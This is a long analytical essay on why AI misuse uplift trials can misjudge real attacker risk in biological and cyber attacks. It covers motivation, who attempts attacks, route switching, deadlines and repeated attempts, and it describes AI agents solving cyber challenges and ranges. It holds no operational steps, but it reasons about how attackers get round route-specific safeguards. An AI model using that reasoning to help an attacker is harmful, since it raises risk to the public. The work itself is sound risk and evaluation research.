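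Uplift studies don't have this exact problem, because people know whether they are using a chatbot. But, like many novices in the desk-based study, they often don't know whether its advice is good, so they may reasonably hesitate to spend a week following it. If models become more reliable and people come to trust them, uplift could grow both because the advice would be better and because more people would do the work needed to use it. A trial run when people trusted models less would underestimate both effects.

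Trusting the AI could also hurt an attacker's chances, because a confident but wrong answer can lead them to put a lot of work into a method that will fail.

### When AI changes how hard people try

People choose how much effort to put into using AI, but access to it may also change how long they keep trying. As a result, a trial can overestimate how much AI helps a determined attacker.

Motivation may explain part of what Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift, the gain that novices made on the first questions in RAND's cyber trial. The study advises companies to prepare for attackers who use AI and become more persistent.

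A hypothetical example shows how much motivation alone could affect results. Two groups of 100 people attempt a series of challenges, one without AI and one with it. Without AI, 20 people get past the first question and the other 80 give up. With AI, 50 get past it. In both groups, half of those who continue finish the series, so AI doesn't help after the first question. The completion rate is 10% without AI and 25% with it, an uplift of 15 percentage points.

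If the people who gave up could have answered the first question but lost heart, the whole 15-point gain comes from encouragement, and attackers who would have kept going anyway would gain nothing. If they instead lacked a basic skill that AI taught them, determined attackers who also lacked it could gain as much as the volunteers, or at least save the time needed to learn it elsewhere. RAND's results don't separate these explanations, so it is unclear how much of the gain on early questions would apply to determined attackers. Encouragement would still increase the danger from half-hearted ones.

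The Active Site trial gives some support to the idea that AI prompts people to act. In the DNA task, for example, people with AI requested materials sooner than people without it, but Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

Participants' own reports do not suggest that AI made them work harder. Each day, they rated the effort their tasks had required. The average rating was 5.7 in both arms in the first week, and by the eighth week it had fallen to 5.1 with AI and 5.4 without. These differences are small, given how much ratings varied from person to person. AI also replaced some work, since participants who had it made fewer internet searches.

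This kind of rating shows how demanding participants found the work, but not how many hours they would have chosen to spend on it, because the trial had fixed sessions and did not allow study at home. AI may make someone more likely to continue with a project for months, but this trial could not have detected that effect.

### Why heavier use did not predict success

In the Active Site trial, participants who used AI more did not clearly do better, though they should have if effort matters as much as the model implies. Among participants with AI, Hong and colleagues compared the average number of tokens per session with success at growing cells. An increase of one standard deviation in tokens was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the 95% interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so the link was not statistically significant. The number of images uploaded did not predict success either,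 with an odds ratio of 0.95.

Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple rule that more AI use brings better results. They suggest that using the models well may take more skill than participants gained from the four-hour course and their own practice. This is a fair reason to doubt that researchers could fix low effort by telling people to use the chatbot more.

But the interval leaves room for a large benefit. For someone with the AI arm's average chance of growing cells successfully, 69%, an odds ratio of 1.39 would mean an increase to about 75%, and the interval ranges from a fall to 61% to a rise to 86%. In the same analysis, a test of nonverbal reasoning, which 127 participants took at the end of the study, clearly predicted success when the researchers analysed both arms together, with an odds ratio of 1.91. Within the AI arm the ratio was almost the same, at 1.84,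 but it was no longer statistically significant. If the AI arm was too small to confirm the value of reasoning ability, it could easily have been too small to detect a similar benefit from heavier use.

Participants also decided for themselves how much to use AI, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. People who are struggling have more reason to ask for help. Suppose a trial has 40 quick learners and 40 slow ones. With light use of AI, 80% of the quick learners and 40% of the slow ones succeed, and heavy use raises both rates by 10 percentage points. Thirty of the quick learners are light users, and 30 of the slow learners are heavy users.

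| | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Quick learners who succeed | 24 of 30 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Slow learners who succeed | 4 of 10 (40%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Everyone who succeeds | 28 of 40 (70%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |

Heavy AI users do worse overall, even though heavy use helps both kinds of learner. The bias can instead make heavy use look more helpful than it is, if conscientious people both use AI more and take more care in the lab.

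The number of tokens is also a poor measure of effort. Pasting in a long document or asking for a long answer uses many tokens with little work, and token counts leave out work such as rereading a short answer or carefully repeating an experiment. The Active Site data therefore do not show that an attacker who worked harder would gain nothing. To find out whether effort matters, researchers would have to assign people at random to different stakes or different amounts of AI use.

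### When AI does most of the work

All of this applies most strongly when AI acts as an adviser and a person has to understand its answer and carry it out. An AI agent can do much of the work itself. Sperisen and colleagues later gave the challenges from RAND's cyber trial to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands on a computer. Using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, the agent solved all of them for less than $20 in total. Its instructions contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and people did little except step in when a process got stuck.

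In the model, this means c has become very small. Almost anyone who expects the agent to help at all will find it worth trying, so the share who make the effort approaches 100% and the measured effect approaches R. On tasks like these, an uninterested volunteer and a determined attacker would get much the same result. More determined people could still do better on harder targets by paying for longer runs or more attempts. In a biology laboratory, where a novice with a chatbot still has to do weeks of work by hand, the difference in effort could remain large.

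## Who attempts an attack, and who does best at it

When AI makes an attack easier to try, more people may try one. An uplift trial can't measure this, because the researchers give the task to everyone who enrols. The harm comes from the few who succeed, who may be very different from the average participant.

### New attackers

Suppose 100 people a year attempt a kind of attack without AI, each with a 2% chance of success, so that 2 succeed on average. AI raises their chance to 3%. It also leads 200 less capable people to try, each with a 1% chance. On average, 3 of the original attackers and 2 of the newcomers now succeed, for a total of 5 a year.

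A trial with volunteers like the original 100 would correctly measure their uplift as 1 percentage point, but that figure implies only 1 extra success a year when there are 3. Crime statistics could mislead in a different way. AI made all of the original attackers better, but the overall success rate falls from 2% to about 1.7%, because there are now 5 successes in 300 attempts. Someone who looked only at the rate might conclude that AI had made attackers worse.

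The newcomers' decision resembles the choice about effort in the model of Chassang and colleagues. A person attempts an attack if the chance of success, multiplied by what success is worth to them, exceeds the cost of trying. Suppose success is worth 100 and an attempt costs 2, in the same units. Someone with a 0.5% chance of success has an expected gain of 0.5, so they don't try. If AI doubles the chance to 1% and cuts the cost to 0.5, the expected gain rises to 1, so they do. In a trial of people like this, AI would raise the success rate by half a percentage point, far too little to detect.

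In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) applies the same reasoning to biological weapons. Someone who expects the work to take a year and have a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance.

Even a useless tool can increase the number of attackers if people believe it works. If AI had not helped the original 100 but its reputation had still drawn in the other 200, there would be 4 successes instead of 2, even though a trial would correctly find no uplift.

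Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) gives a reason to worry that AI will lead more people to attempt attacks. It describes modern AI as "a universal adviser to help people do harmful things", available to people who could never have found or hired such an adviser. It is much less certain how many of them would use it that way. Publicity does not always attract terrorists to a method. Righetti notes that COVID-19 does not appear to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State think more about biological weapons, though people acting alone may respond differently.

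### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

Risk analysts can estimate the effect on success rates separately from the effect on the number of attempts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, do this for nine kinds of cyberattack. They define efficacy uplift as a ratio of success rates:

efficacy uplift = P(success with AI) ÷ P(success without AI)

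Volume uplift is a ratio of the numbers of attempts:

volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts per attacker, without AI)

In the example of the 100 attackers and 200 newcomers, efficacy uplift is 1.67% ÷ 2% = 0.83 and volume uplift is 300 ÷ 100 = 3. Their product is 2.5, which is the rise from 2 successes to 5. A trial comes closest to measuring efficacy uplift, but for a fixed group of people. For the original attackers alone, efficacy uplift would be 1.5, since their chance of success rises from 2% to 3%.

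The number of attacks can grow because more people attack or because each of them attacks more often. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates these two effects separately, because AI affects them for different reasons. A stronger incentive to attack brings in more people, while faster work lets each person attack more often.

Target uplift is the extent to which attackers can move on to larger, richer and perhaps better-defended victims. It has no simple formula, so Murray and colleagues compared attacks on small and large targets. For ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, they estimated that AI would add attackers against small companies but few against large ones. For sabotage of infrastructure, they estimated that AI would add relatively more attackers against large facilities, although successful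 attacks would still increase more at small ones. In a trial, the researchers choose the target, so participants can't move on to a bigger one.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative. Nine human experts supplied the estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, supplied the rest while posing as five different experts. The largest estimated increases in volume were in phishing by amateurs and data theft by slightly more capable attackers. For the one scenario that both estimated, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

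The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Still, the disagreement suggests that the experts know least about how many people attempt an attack, which trials can't measure either.

Experts discussing ransomware gave reasons why AI might add fewer attackers than its technical ability suggests. Many ransomware attackers are affiliates, who carry out attacks with a criminal group's software. Some thought the hardest part of becoming an affiliate was not technical. The group LockBit, for example, asked affiliates for a one-bitcoin deposit. Others thought newcomers could do without a group by reusing old published code, but a group's threats are more credible if victims know its name.

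Attackers also differ greatly in how often they attack. Eight sellers of access to hacked networks reportedly account for 80% of all such listings. A trial counts every participant equally, so its average can badly misstate AI's effect on attacks. Suppose two groups launch 40 attacks each per year and eight other groups launch 20 in total. If AI raises the success rate of the eight by 10 percentage points and doesn't change that of the two, the average uplift is 8 points per group but only 2 points per attack.

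### When one success is enough

For most crimes, the number of successes determines the damage. For an attack that could kill a very large number of people, the main concern is whether anyone succeeds at all. If N attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^N, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 1,000 independent attempts has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If AI raises the chance per attempt to 0.3%, the chance of at least one success rises to 95%.

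Almost no trial is large enough to detect that change. Researchers would need nearly 8,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of finding a difference between 0.1% and 0.3% at the usual significance level. In a trial the size of Active Site's, there would be a 74% chance that nobody in either arm succeeded.

The formula relies heavily on the attempts being independent. Attackers who use the same model may get the same wrong advice and fail together. Suppose the model's method has a 50% chance of working. If it works, each attempt has a 0.6% chance of success, and if it doesn't, every attempt fails. Each attempt's overall chance of success is still 0.3%, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is now about 50% instead of 95%. The expected number of successes is 3 either way, but with a shared method there are usually either several successes or none.

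Differences in skill instead raise the chance that at least one attacker succeeds, though usually not by much. If 10 attackers each have a 30% chance of success and the other 990 have none, the average is again 0.3%, and the chance of at least one success is 97%.

Researchers also assume independence within a single attempt when they test several stages of an attack in separate studies and multiply the success rates. Righetti gives an example that borrows a 3% error rate from surgery. If a person has a 97% chance of completing each of 14 difficult steps, the chance of completing all 14 is 65%. But a surgeon who has done ten operations without error is probably better than average, and less likely to make a mistake in the eleventh, so the true figure should be higher.

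Multiplying the average success rates of separate stages can produce a large error. Suppose half of a group has an 80% chance of passing each of two stages and the other half always fails. The average success rate at each stage is 40%, and multiplying the two rates gives 16%. But 32% of the group would complete both stages, because everyone who passes the first is from the capable half and has an 80% chance of passing the second.

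### The best result and the average

If people's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of 10 people will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, where the standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. The best of 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

Suppose that people without AI score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so that the best of 100 scores about 75. The table compares two hypothetical tools. One widens the spread of scores, because some people use it very well and others make mistakes by following it. The other narrows the spread, because it helps low scorers a lot but doesn't help someone who would score 75 alone.

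| | No AI | Tool that widens the spread | Tool that levels skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 15 | 6 |
| Best of 100, on average | 75 | 88 | 75 |
| People who score above 55 | 31% | 37% | 80% |
| People who score above 80 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 0.04% |

The same average uplift can be harmless or alarming, depending on how hard the task is. A trial that compared averages would find no effect for the first tool and a gain of 10 points for the second. If a harmful task requires a score of 80, the first tool is the dangerous one, since it raises the share of people who can do the task from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 44. If the task requires only 55, the second tool is more dangerous, because it more than doubles the number of people who can do it.

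Strong attackers can also choose not to use a tool that makes them worse. Someone who would score 90 alone scores only 84 with the levelling tool. In a trial, that person might keep using the tool because the study is about it.

When attackers can choose whether to use AI, an average effect of zero can become a gain. Suppose AI adds 10 points for half of all attackers and subtracts 10 points for the other half. The average effect is zero if they all use it, but a gain of 5 points if those it hurts ignore it.

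Murray and colleagues' estimates for state espionage implied that the AI models of late 2025 would reduce the harm done by the most capable attackers, by misleading them or getting in their way. A language model produced the estimates, and its output included the caveat that such attackers could probably limit these problems. They could also choose not to use AI. Part of the reduction came from the method, because the language model tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the averages. There is little reason to believe that AI would make these attackers less dangerous.

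But people can choose not to use a harmful tool only if they notice that it is hurting them. Participants in Active Site's trial were free to ignore the chatbots, and many still followed wrong advice.

### What a trial can't show about individuals

A randomised trial shows the distribution of scores in each arm, so researchers can compare the spread and the best results as well as the averages. But as with the tutored pupils, it doesn't show how any one person's score changed.

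Suppose 10% of people succeed in each arm of a trial, one with AI and one without. The same people may have succeeded either way, or AI may have enabled 10% to succeed and misled a different 10% who would have managed without it. The trial's data fit both cases equally well. But if attackers could each choose what worked best for them, 10% would succeed in the first case and 20% in the second. In Active Site's trial, 5.2% succeeded with AI and 6.6% without, so between 6.6% and 11.8% of such people could have succeeded if each had made the right choice about using AI. Allowing for chance would widen that range.

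In the desk-based biology study, ten people each worked both with and without AI. This design doesn't fully solve the problem, because anyone who repeats a task has already practiced it.

Trials are also least reliable for the highest scores. Unless researchers set out to recruit people from the top 1% of the population, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none. The figure of 2.5 standard deviations also depends on scores following a bell curve. If a few people are exceptionally good, the best attacker could be much further ahead of the average, and a small trial might include none of them.

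### Evidence that AI helps weaker attackers more

Studies offer some evidence that AI narrows skill gaps. In RAND's cyber trial, for instance, Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained more than technical participants, though the difference was uncertain.

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues focused on "script kiddies", low-skilled, opportunistic hackers who typically rely on other people's tools. The researchers designed eight tasks that such a hacker might realistically try and divided each into steps. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts, either with code written by AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone.

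On average, participants with the code got 0.88 steps further (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis, which combined the effects on the separate tasks, estimated a 59% chance that a random participant with the code would do better than a random participant without it (interval 46% to 72%). The interval includes 50%, which would mean no difference, so the result was not statistically significant. Che and colleagues think eight tasks were probably too few.

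Among participants who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers when they had the code. Someone four steps behind would end up about two steps behind.

A tool that levels skill would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. The top performers had fewer steps left to gain. And if the researchers ranked people by their results without the code, some of those at the bottom may have had bad luck and would have done better on their next task without any help (regression to the mean). The top performers in this study were also novices, so the result is not evidence about how much AI helps experts.

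### Novices or experts

People who study misuse disagree about whether to worry more about novices or experts. The argument for worrying more about novices starts with how many of them there are. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have a PhD in laboratory biology and enough money to buy the equipment for a biological attack. Another 20 million have the money and a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million more have the money but neither qualification. If one person in a million in each group wanted to cause an epidemic, there would be 20 people with such a bachelor's degree but probably none with the PhD.

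Experts may pose the greater risk because they are more likely to succeed and perhaps more likely to try. Righetti estimates that, without AI, about 20% of the PhDs could make a dangerous virus in a laboratory, compared with 1% of the graduates. So although graduates outnumber PhDs 130 to 1, capable graduates outnumber capable PhDs by only about 7 to 1. Righetti also assumes that a capable PhD is ten times as likely to try as a capable graduate, because experts are more aware of the possibility and have better odds of success. Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks, was an anthrax researcher.

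Righetti then considers a hypothetical AI system that raises the share of graduates who can do the laboratory work from 1% to 11% and helps with planning. Righetti assumes that it would double the PhDs' success rate to 40%, raise everyone else's from 0.1% to 1%, and double the share of capable people without PhDs who try. Multiplying these central estimates by Righetti's estimates of how many people would overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory gives the following figures.

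| | Biology PhDs | Graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack, without AI | 20,000 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| Chance per year that one of them does, without AI | 0.6% | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| People able to carry out an attack, with AI | 40,000 | 570,000 | 520,000 |
| Chance per year that one of them does, with AI | 1.2% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

People with PhDs account for about three-quarters of the danger without AI, but only about a fifth with it. Nearly half of the total increase in danger comes from the assumption that more people would attempt an attack, which no laboratory trial could check.

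All these numbers are very uncertain. Righetti estimates that only about one attack in five would start an epidemic, and that with such an AI system the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 1% (90% range 0.15% to 13%). The experts and forecasters Righetti surveyed also thought people with PhDs were far more likely than others to attempt an attack, but their estimates varied enormously.

*Who Should We Fear More* comes to a similar conclusion with a more abstract model. In the model, an attack is a series of independent steps, and powerful actors are rare but more likely to complete each one. The likely perpetrator of an attack with many steps is therefore powerful, but as the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

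A simple version has 10 experts, who pass each step 90% of the time, and 10,000 novices, who pass each step 30% of the time. With ten steps, 3.5 experts and 0.06 novices complete the chain on average. With five steps, 5.9 experts and 24 novices do. An AI agent that reliably did half the steps could therefore make novices the main danger, even if they were no better at the other half.

AI can also help both groups at once. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how agents that operate specialised biological AI tools raise the "floor" by making the tools usable for novices, and the "ceiling" by letting experts generate and test many more designs. In cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues found that AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or vice versa.

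Some argue for testing experts first because they are likely to benefit sooner. A trained biologist who is stuck on one step needs less help from a model than a beginner who is stuck on ten, and is more likely to recognise a wrong answer. A developer who waits until novices succeed in a trial may therefore learn too late that experts could already do so. But on Righetti's figures, testing experts would miss most of the added danger, because the changes among PhDs add about 0.6 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, while the changes among everyone else add more than 4.

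## Trying again, and changing the route or the tool

An attacker who fails can usually try again. They can also switch methods or wait for a better AI model. A trial prevents most of this because it ends on a fixed date and the researchers choose the task and the models.

### What a deadline does to uplift

Suppose someone working on a difficult task has a 1% chance of succeeding each day without AI and a 2% chance with it. If the daily chance, p, never changes, the chance of having succeeded by day t is

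P(success by day t) = 1 − (1 − p)^t

The uplift that a trial finds then depends heavily on how long the trial lasts.

| Length of trial | Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 4.9% | 9.6% | 4.7 points | 1.96 |
| 40 days | 33.1% | 55.4% | 22.3 points | 1.67 |
| 69 days | 50.0% | 75.2% | 25.2 points | 1.50 |
| 365 days | 97.4% | 99.9% | 2.5 points | 1.03 |

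In every row, AI doubles the daily chance of success. The difference in the share of people who have finished is largest after about ten weeks. It is small in a five-day trial, because almost nobody has finished yet, and in a one-year trial, because almost everybody has.

The average time to success is 1/p, which is 100 days without AI and 50 days with it. AI hardly changes whether someone prepared to work for a year will succeed, but it saves them 50 days on average. A criminal who starts again after each success would average about 3.7 successes a year without AI and 7.3 with it, so a tool that barely changes the chance of succeeding within a year could still double the number of crimes.

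Researchers should therefore report time to success as well as the completion rate, but a deadline distorts measures of time too. In the 40-day trial, the people who finish take an average of 19 days without AI and 18 days with it. AI appears to save only about a day because the trial ends before the slow successes that would have raised both averages. RAND's cyber trial also compared speed among finishers, so its figures could have the same problem.

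A better measure, the restricted mean survival time, includes everyone and counts people who never finished as having taken the full length of the trial. In the 40-day example, it is 33.1 days without AI and 27.7 days with it. The saving is about 5 days, still far below the true saving of 50.

Hong and colleagues used this measure and found that people in the AI arm succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than people in the internet arm. Almost a third of the AI arm and nearly half of the internet arm had not succeeded by the end, so AI could save much more time for people who kept going until they succeeded. The six-day figure is also a rough guide to speed at that task, because participants worked on several tasks at once. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in time for the other tasks, or for the three core tasks together.

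The deadline was tighter for some tasks than for others. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce a virus, and the researchers released the tasks on different dates. Someone who took six weeks to grow cells had only two weeks left for the virus task. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may need to last longer. They also think people who reached the later steps might have been more likely to finish eventually, which would favor the AI arm, but the trial can't confirm this.

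The assumption that everyone would eventually succeed is optimistic. If only 20% of people could ever do a task without AI, and 50% could with it, the difference would grow towards 30 percentage points and stay there, however long the trial lasted. A short trial can't easily distinguish a tool that speeds people up from one that lets more people succeed at all. Researchers can get some idea by plotting the share of each arm that has succeeded by each day. If both curves are still climbing on the last day, some people in each arm would have succeeded with more time.

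Giving up limits how long an attacker tries, much as a deadline would. If the daily chance of success is again 1% without AI and 2% with it, and 5% of those who have not yet succeeded give up each day, about 17% eventually succeed without AI and 29% with it. The 12-point gap never closes because the people who would have caught up have stopped trying.

### Learning from failure

A constant daily chance also implies that people learn nothing from their failures. In practice, someone whose experiment fails may work out why and correct the mistake.

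In a simple model of repeated attempts, a beginner's method contains four mistakes, and an attempt succeeds only once all four are corrected. After each failed attempt, a beginner without AI has a 20% chance of finding and correcting one mistake. With AI, the chance is 50%, because a chatbot can suggest what went wrong.

| Attempts allowed | Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 0% | 0% |
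| 5 | 0.2% | 6% |
| 10 | 9% | 75% |
| 40 | 97% | Almost 100% |

A trial that allowed four attempts would find no uplift, even though AI would reduce the average number of attempts needed from 21 to 9. A short trial is more likely to miss what AI can do for someone who keeps trying if people learn as they go than if their chance of success stays constant.

AI could also slow learning. If a chatbot misidentifies the faulty step, the beginner will try to correct something that wasn't broken. If that reduced the chance of finding a mistake to 10%, the average number of attempts would rise to 41. This is a realistic possibility for 2025 models, given how often the models gave wrong advice in the DNA task.

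How fast people learn also depends on how clearly they can see what went wrong. Active Site's participants could have their assembled DNA checked daily, with results within 24 hours. An attacker may wait longer or get no clear answer, and would then learn less from each attempt. This would slow people with and without AI, so it could raise or lower uplift. Hong and colleagues found that people in the AI arm needed fewer attempts to grow cells, but they found no significant difference in the number of attempts for the other tasks.

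Success rates can also fall as a trial goes on, even if no individual gets worse. Suppose half of a group has a 4% chance of success each day and the other half has none. The average on the first day is 2%, but it falls as the capable people finish and the others remain. After 40 days, 40% have succeeded, compared with the 55% that a constant 2% would give. Researchers who extrapolate from a short trial can therefore overestimate later success if participants differ a lot in ability, or underestimate it if participants learn quickly.

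### Choosing the best route

Trial participants work on the task they are given. An attacker wants to reach a goal and can take whichever route offers the best chance. Where pᵣ is the chance of success by route r, and "max" means the highest value among all the routes,

attacker uplift = max pᵣ(with AI) − max pᵣ(without AI)

In the following example, AI doesn't help with route A but helps a lot with route B.

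| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Route B | 2% | 15% | 13 points |
| Best available route | 10% (A) | 15% (B) | 5 points |

A trial of route A would find no uplift, and a trial of route B would find an uplift of 13 points. Even if both trials were flawless, neither would give the attacker's actual gain of 5 points, which comes from switching from route A to route B. The average of the two trials, 6.5 points, is also wrong.

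The attacker gains at least the uplift on the route that was best without AI, because they could stay on that route. They gain at most the uplift on the route that is best with AI, because they could already have taken that route without AI. In the example, these limits are 0 and 13 points. If AI had raised the success rate on route B only from 2% to 9%, a trial of B would have shown 7 points of uplift, but the attacker would have gained nothing because route A would still have been better.

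Some attackers have time to try both routes. If the two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.9 × 0.98) = 11.8% without AI and 1 − (0.9 × 0.85) = 23.5% with it. AI then adds almost 12 percentage points instead of 5.

The formula assumes that attackers know which route is best. A novice who picks at random has a 6% chance of success without AI. A chatbot that only tells them to take route A raises that to 10% without making them any better at either route. In a trial that assigns the task, the researchers have already chosen the route for everyone, so the result leaves out the value of such advice.

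AI help with one part of an attack may change little. One example is phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages to trick people into handing over passwords or money. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, note that AI can write convincing phishing emails, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group saw a sudden drop that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free website addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited the criminals. If writing takes 10 hours of a 100-hour operation and AI reduces it to 1 hour, the criminal saves only 9% of the total time.

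Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt AI, and figures from 2023 are weak evidence about the much better models of 2026. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails suspicious on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a trial that measured how convincing the emails were would measure a quality these scammers don't want.

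### The same objection in terrorism risk analysis

Terrorism analysts had a similar argument before modern chatbots existed. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of biological attacks with an event tree, a diagram in which every branch has a probability. Engineers use event trees to study nuclear reactor accidents and storm damage. The department also included terrorists' decisions in its tree and assigned them probabilities as though they were random events.

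In 2008, a committee of the US National Research Council objected to how the Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of biological attacks. According to *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the committee's report, the probabilities the department assigned to terrorists' decisions did not depend on how much damage an attack would do. But terrorists choose their methods and targets for the damage they expect to cause, and unlike storms, they respond to the defences they see.

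Assuming that the probability of each attack stays fixed can make a defence look much better than it is. Suppose attack A would do 100 units of damage and attack B would do 90, and analysts estimate that terrorists will choose A 80% of the time. The expected damage is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 = 98. A new defence reduces the damage from A to 20. If the analysts keep the same probabilities, expected damage falls to 34, a reduction of about two-thirds. But terrorists who want to do as much damage as possible would switch from A to B, so the damage would fall only from 100 to 90.

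The committee recommended models in which terrorists' choices are decisions. One of its proposals has three stages. The defender first chooses investments, d, that are too large to hide. The attacker sees them and picks the attack, a, that will do the most damage. The defender then uses whatever is in place to limit the harm, and m is the choice of response. The defender's problem is to find

min over d of [ max over a of ( min over m of ( damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m) ) ) ]

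The defender looks for the investment that leaves the least damage after the attacker's best reply. This assumes that the attacker wants to maximise whatever the defender wants to minimise. The committee thought this reasonable for al-Qaeda but noted that other terrorists might have different priorities. Against such attackers, the defender does at least as well as the model predicts.

The best way to spend money on protection also depends on whether the threat is random or deliberate. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) work out how best to divide a limited budget in each case. The defender should concentrate money on the sites where it has the greatest effect when the threat is random, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites when facing an adversary.

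A small example shows why. An attack on site A would cause a loss of 100, and an attack on site B would cause a loss of 90. The defender has 30 units of money, and each unit spent reduces the loss at A by 2 or the loss at B by 3.

| How the defender spends 30 units | Loss at A | Loss at B | Average loss if chance picks the site | Loss if an attacker picks the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on B | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
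| 20 on A and 10 on B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Spending everything on B is better if a storm is equally likely to hit either site, but much worse against an attacker, because it leaves A completely exposed. Golany and colleagues also show that neither solution matches the common practice of dividing money in proportion to risk.

AI developers could make the same mistake with uplift studies. If a trial finds that a model gives dangerous help with one route, and the developer adds safeguards only for that route, attackers can switch to the next best one. If the safeguards reduce the chance of success on the tested route from 15% to 3%, but an untested route remains at 14%, the attacker's best chance falls only from 15% to 14%.

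Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, add that terrorists can research their options before deciding. An analyst may think that each of two independent attacks has a 50% chance of working, and conclude that an attempt will succeed half the time. A terrorist who can find out in advance which attacks would work has a 75% chance of success, because the attempt fails only if neither would work. The 50% may fairly reflect the analyst's uncertainty, but the terrorist has better information.

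Fixed probabilities keep the problem small enough to solve. An analyst can estimate each branch separately and combine expert opinion, equations and simulations in one event tree. The National Research Council's committee accepted that event trees have this flexibility and recommended using other models alongside them. It also said that nobody yet knew how long its game-theory approach would take to compute for problems of realistic size.

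Current models of AI risk use a similar simplification. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a way to compare the danger thresholds that different AI companies use. They calculate the expected harm from each route to an attack as

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

and add up the difference that AI makes across all routes. The number of attempts can change when AI arrives, but the analysts have to supply it. If 100 attackers used route A in the earlier example and the analysts left them there, the formula would show no additional harm from AI. If the analysts moved all 100 to route B, it would show 15 successes instead of 10. Anterola and colleagues describe their own inputs for cyberattacks as illustrative, and found the evidence on biological attacks too thin to support a number at all.

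Fixed probabilities save analysts less work than they seem to. In a model where attackers choose, analysts don't have to guess how often terrorists will pick each attack, because the model calculates this from the damage each attack would do. The committee thought analysts could build the simplest version of such a model, a decision tree, fairly quickly with ordinary commercial software. Analysts would still need to estimate the chance of success and the damage for every route, including routes that no trial has tested.

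Modelling attackers as perfect optimisers can also exaggerate the threat. Real attackers have limited information and may stick with a method they know. If only half of the attackers in the earlier example noticed that route B had become better, their average gain would be 2.5 points instead of 5. The committee recommended red teaming, in which people play the attacker and try to win, partly because it shows how human limits and group behaviour affect what attackers do. Fixed probabilities are easiest to defend for short-term estimates, when neither the defences nor the available tools have changed much.

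### When a better tool arrives

The tools available to attackers have changed quickly. Almost no one completed the harder challenges in RAND's original cyber trial, which ended in January 2026. When Sperisen and colleagues retested those challenges with Claude Code, the agent solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The retest was published in June but described AI as of April, so the trial's near-zero completion rates on those challenges were out of date as a guide to attackers within about three months.

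Between the trial and the retest, the models improved and an agent replaced the person using a chatbot, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The retest also had no control group, so it did not measure uplift directly. But almost nobody had completed the harder challenges without AI, and a novice who could get the agent running would now complete them. Sperisen and colleagues think installing the agent may still deter some non-technical people, though chatbots can help with that.

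In one case, a model used progress that a different model had left on the target system, which saved time and money. In a strict comparison of models, researchers would regard this as contamination because the second model did not start from scratch. But an attacker who changes tools halfway through an attack can keep the progress already made, so testing each tool from the beginning may underestimate what several can do in turn.

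The UK AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. In April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, Claude Mythos Preview completed a range representing a small, weakly defended company in 3 of 10 attempts. An attacker whose first attempt fails can run the model again. If each run had an independent 30% chance of success, five runs would give an 83% chance of at least one success, and ten would give 97%.

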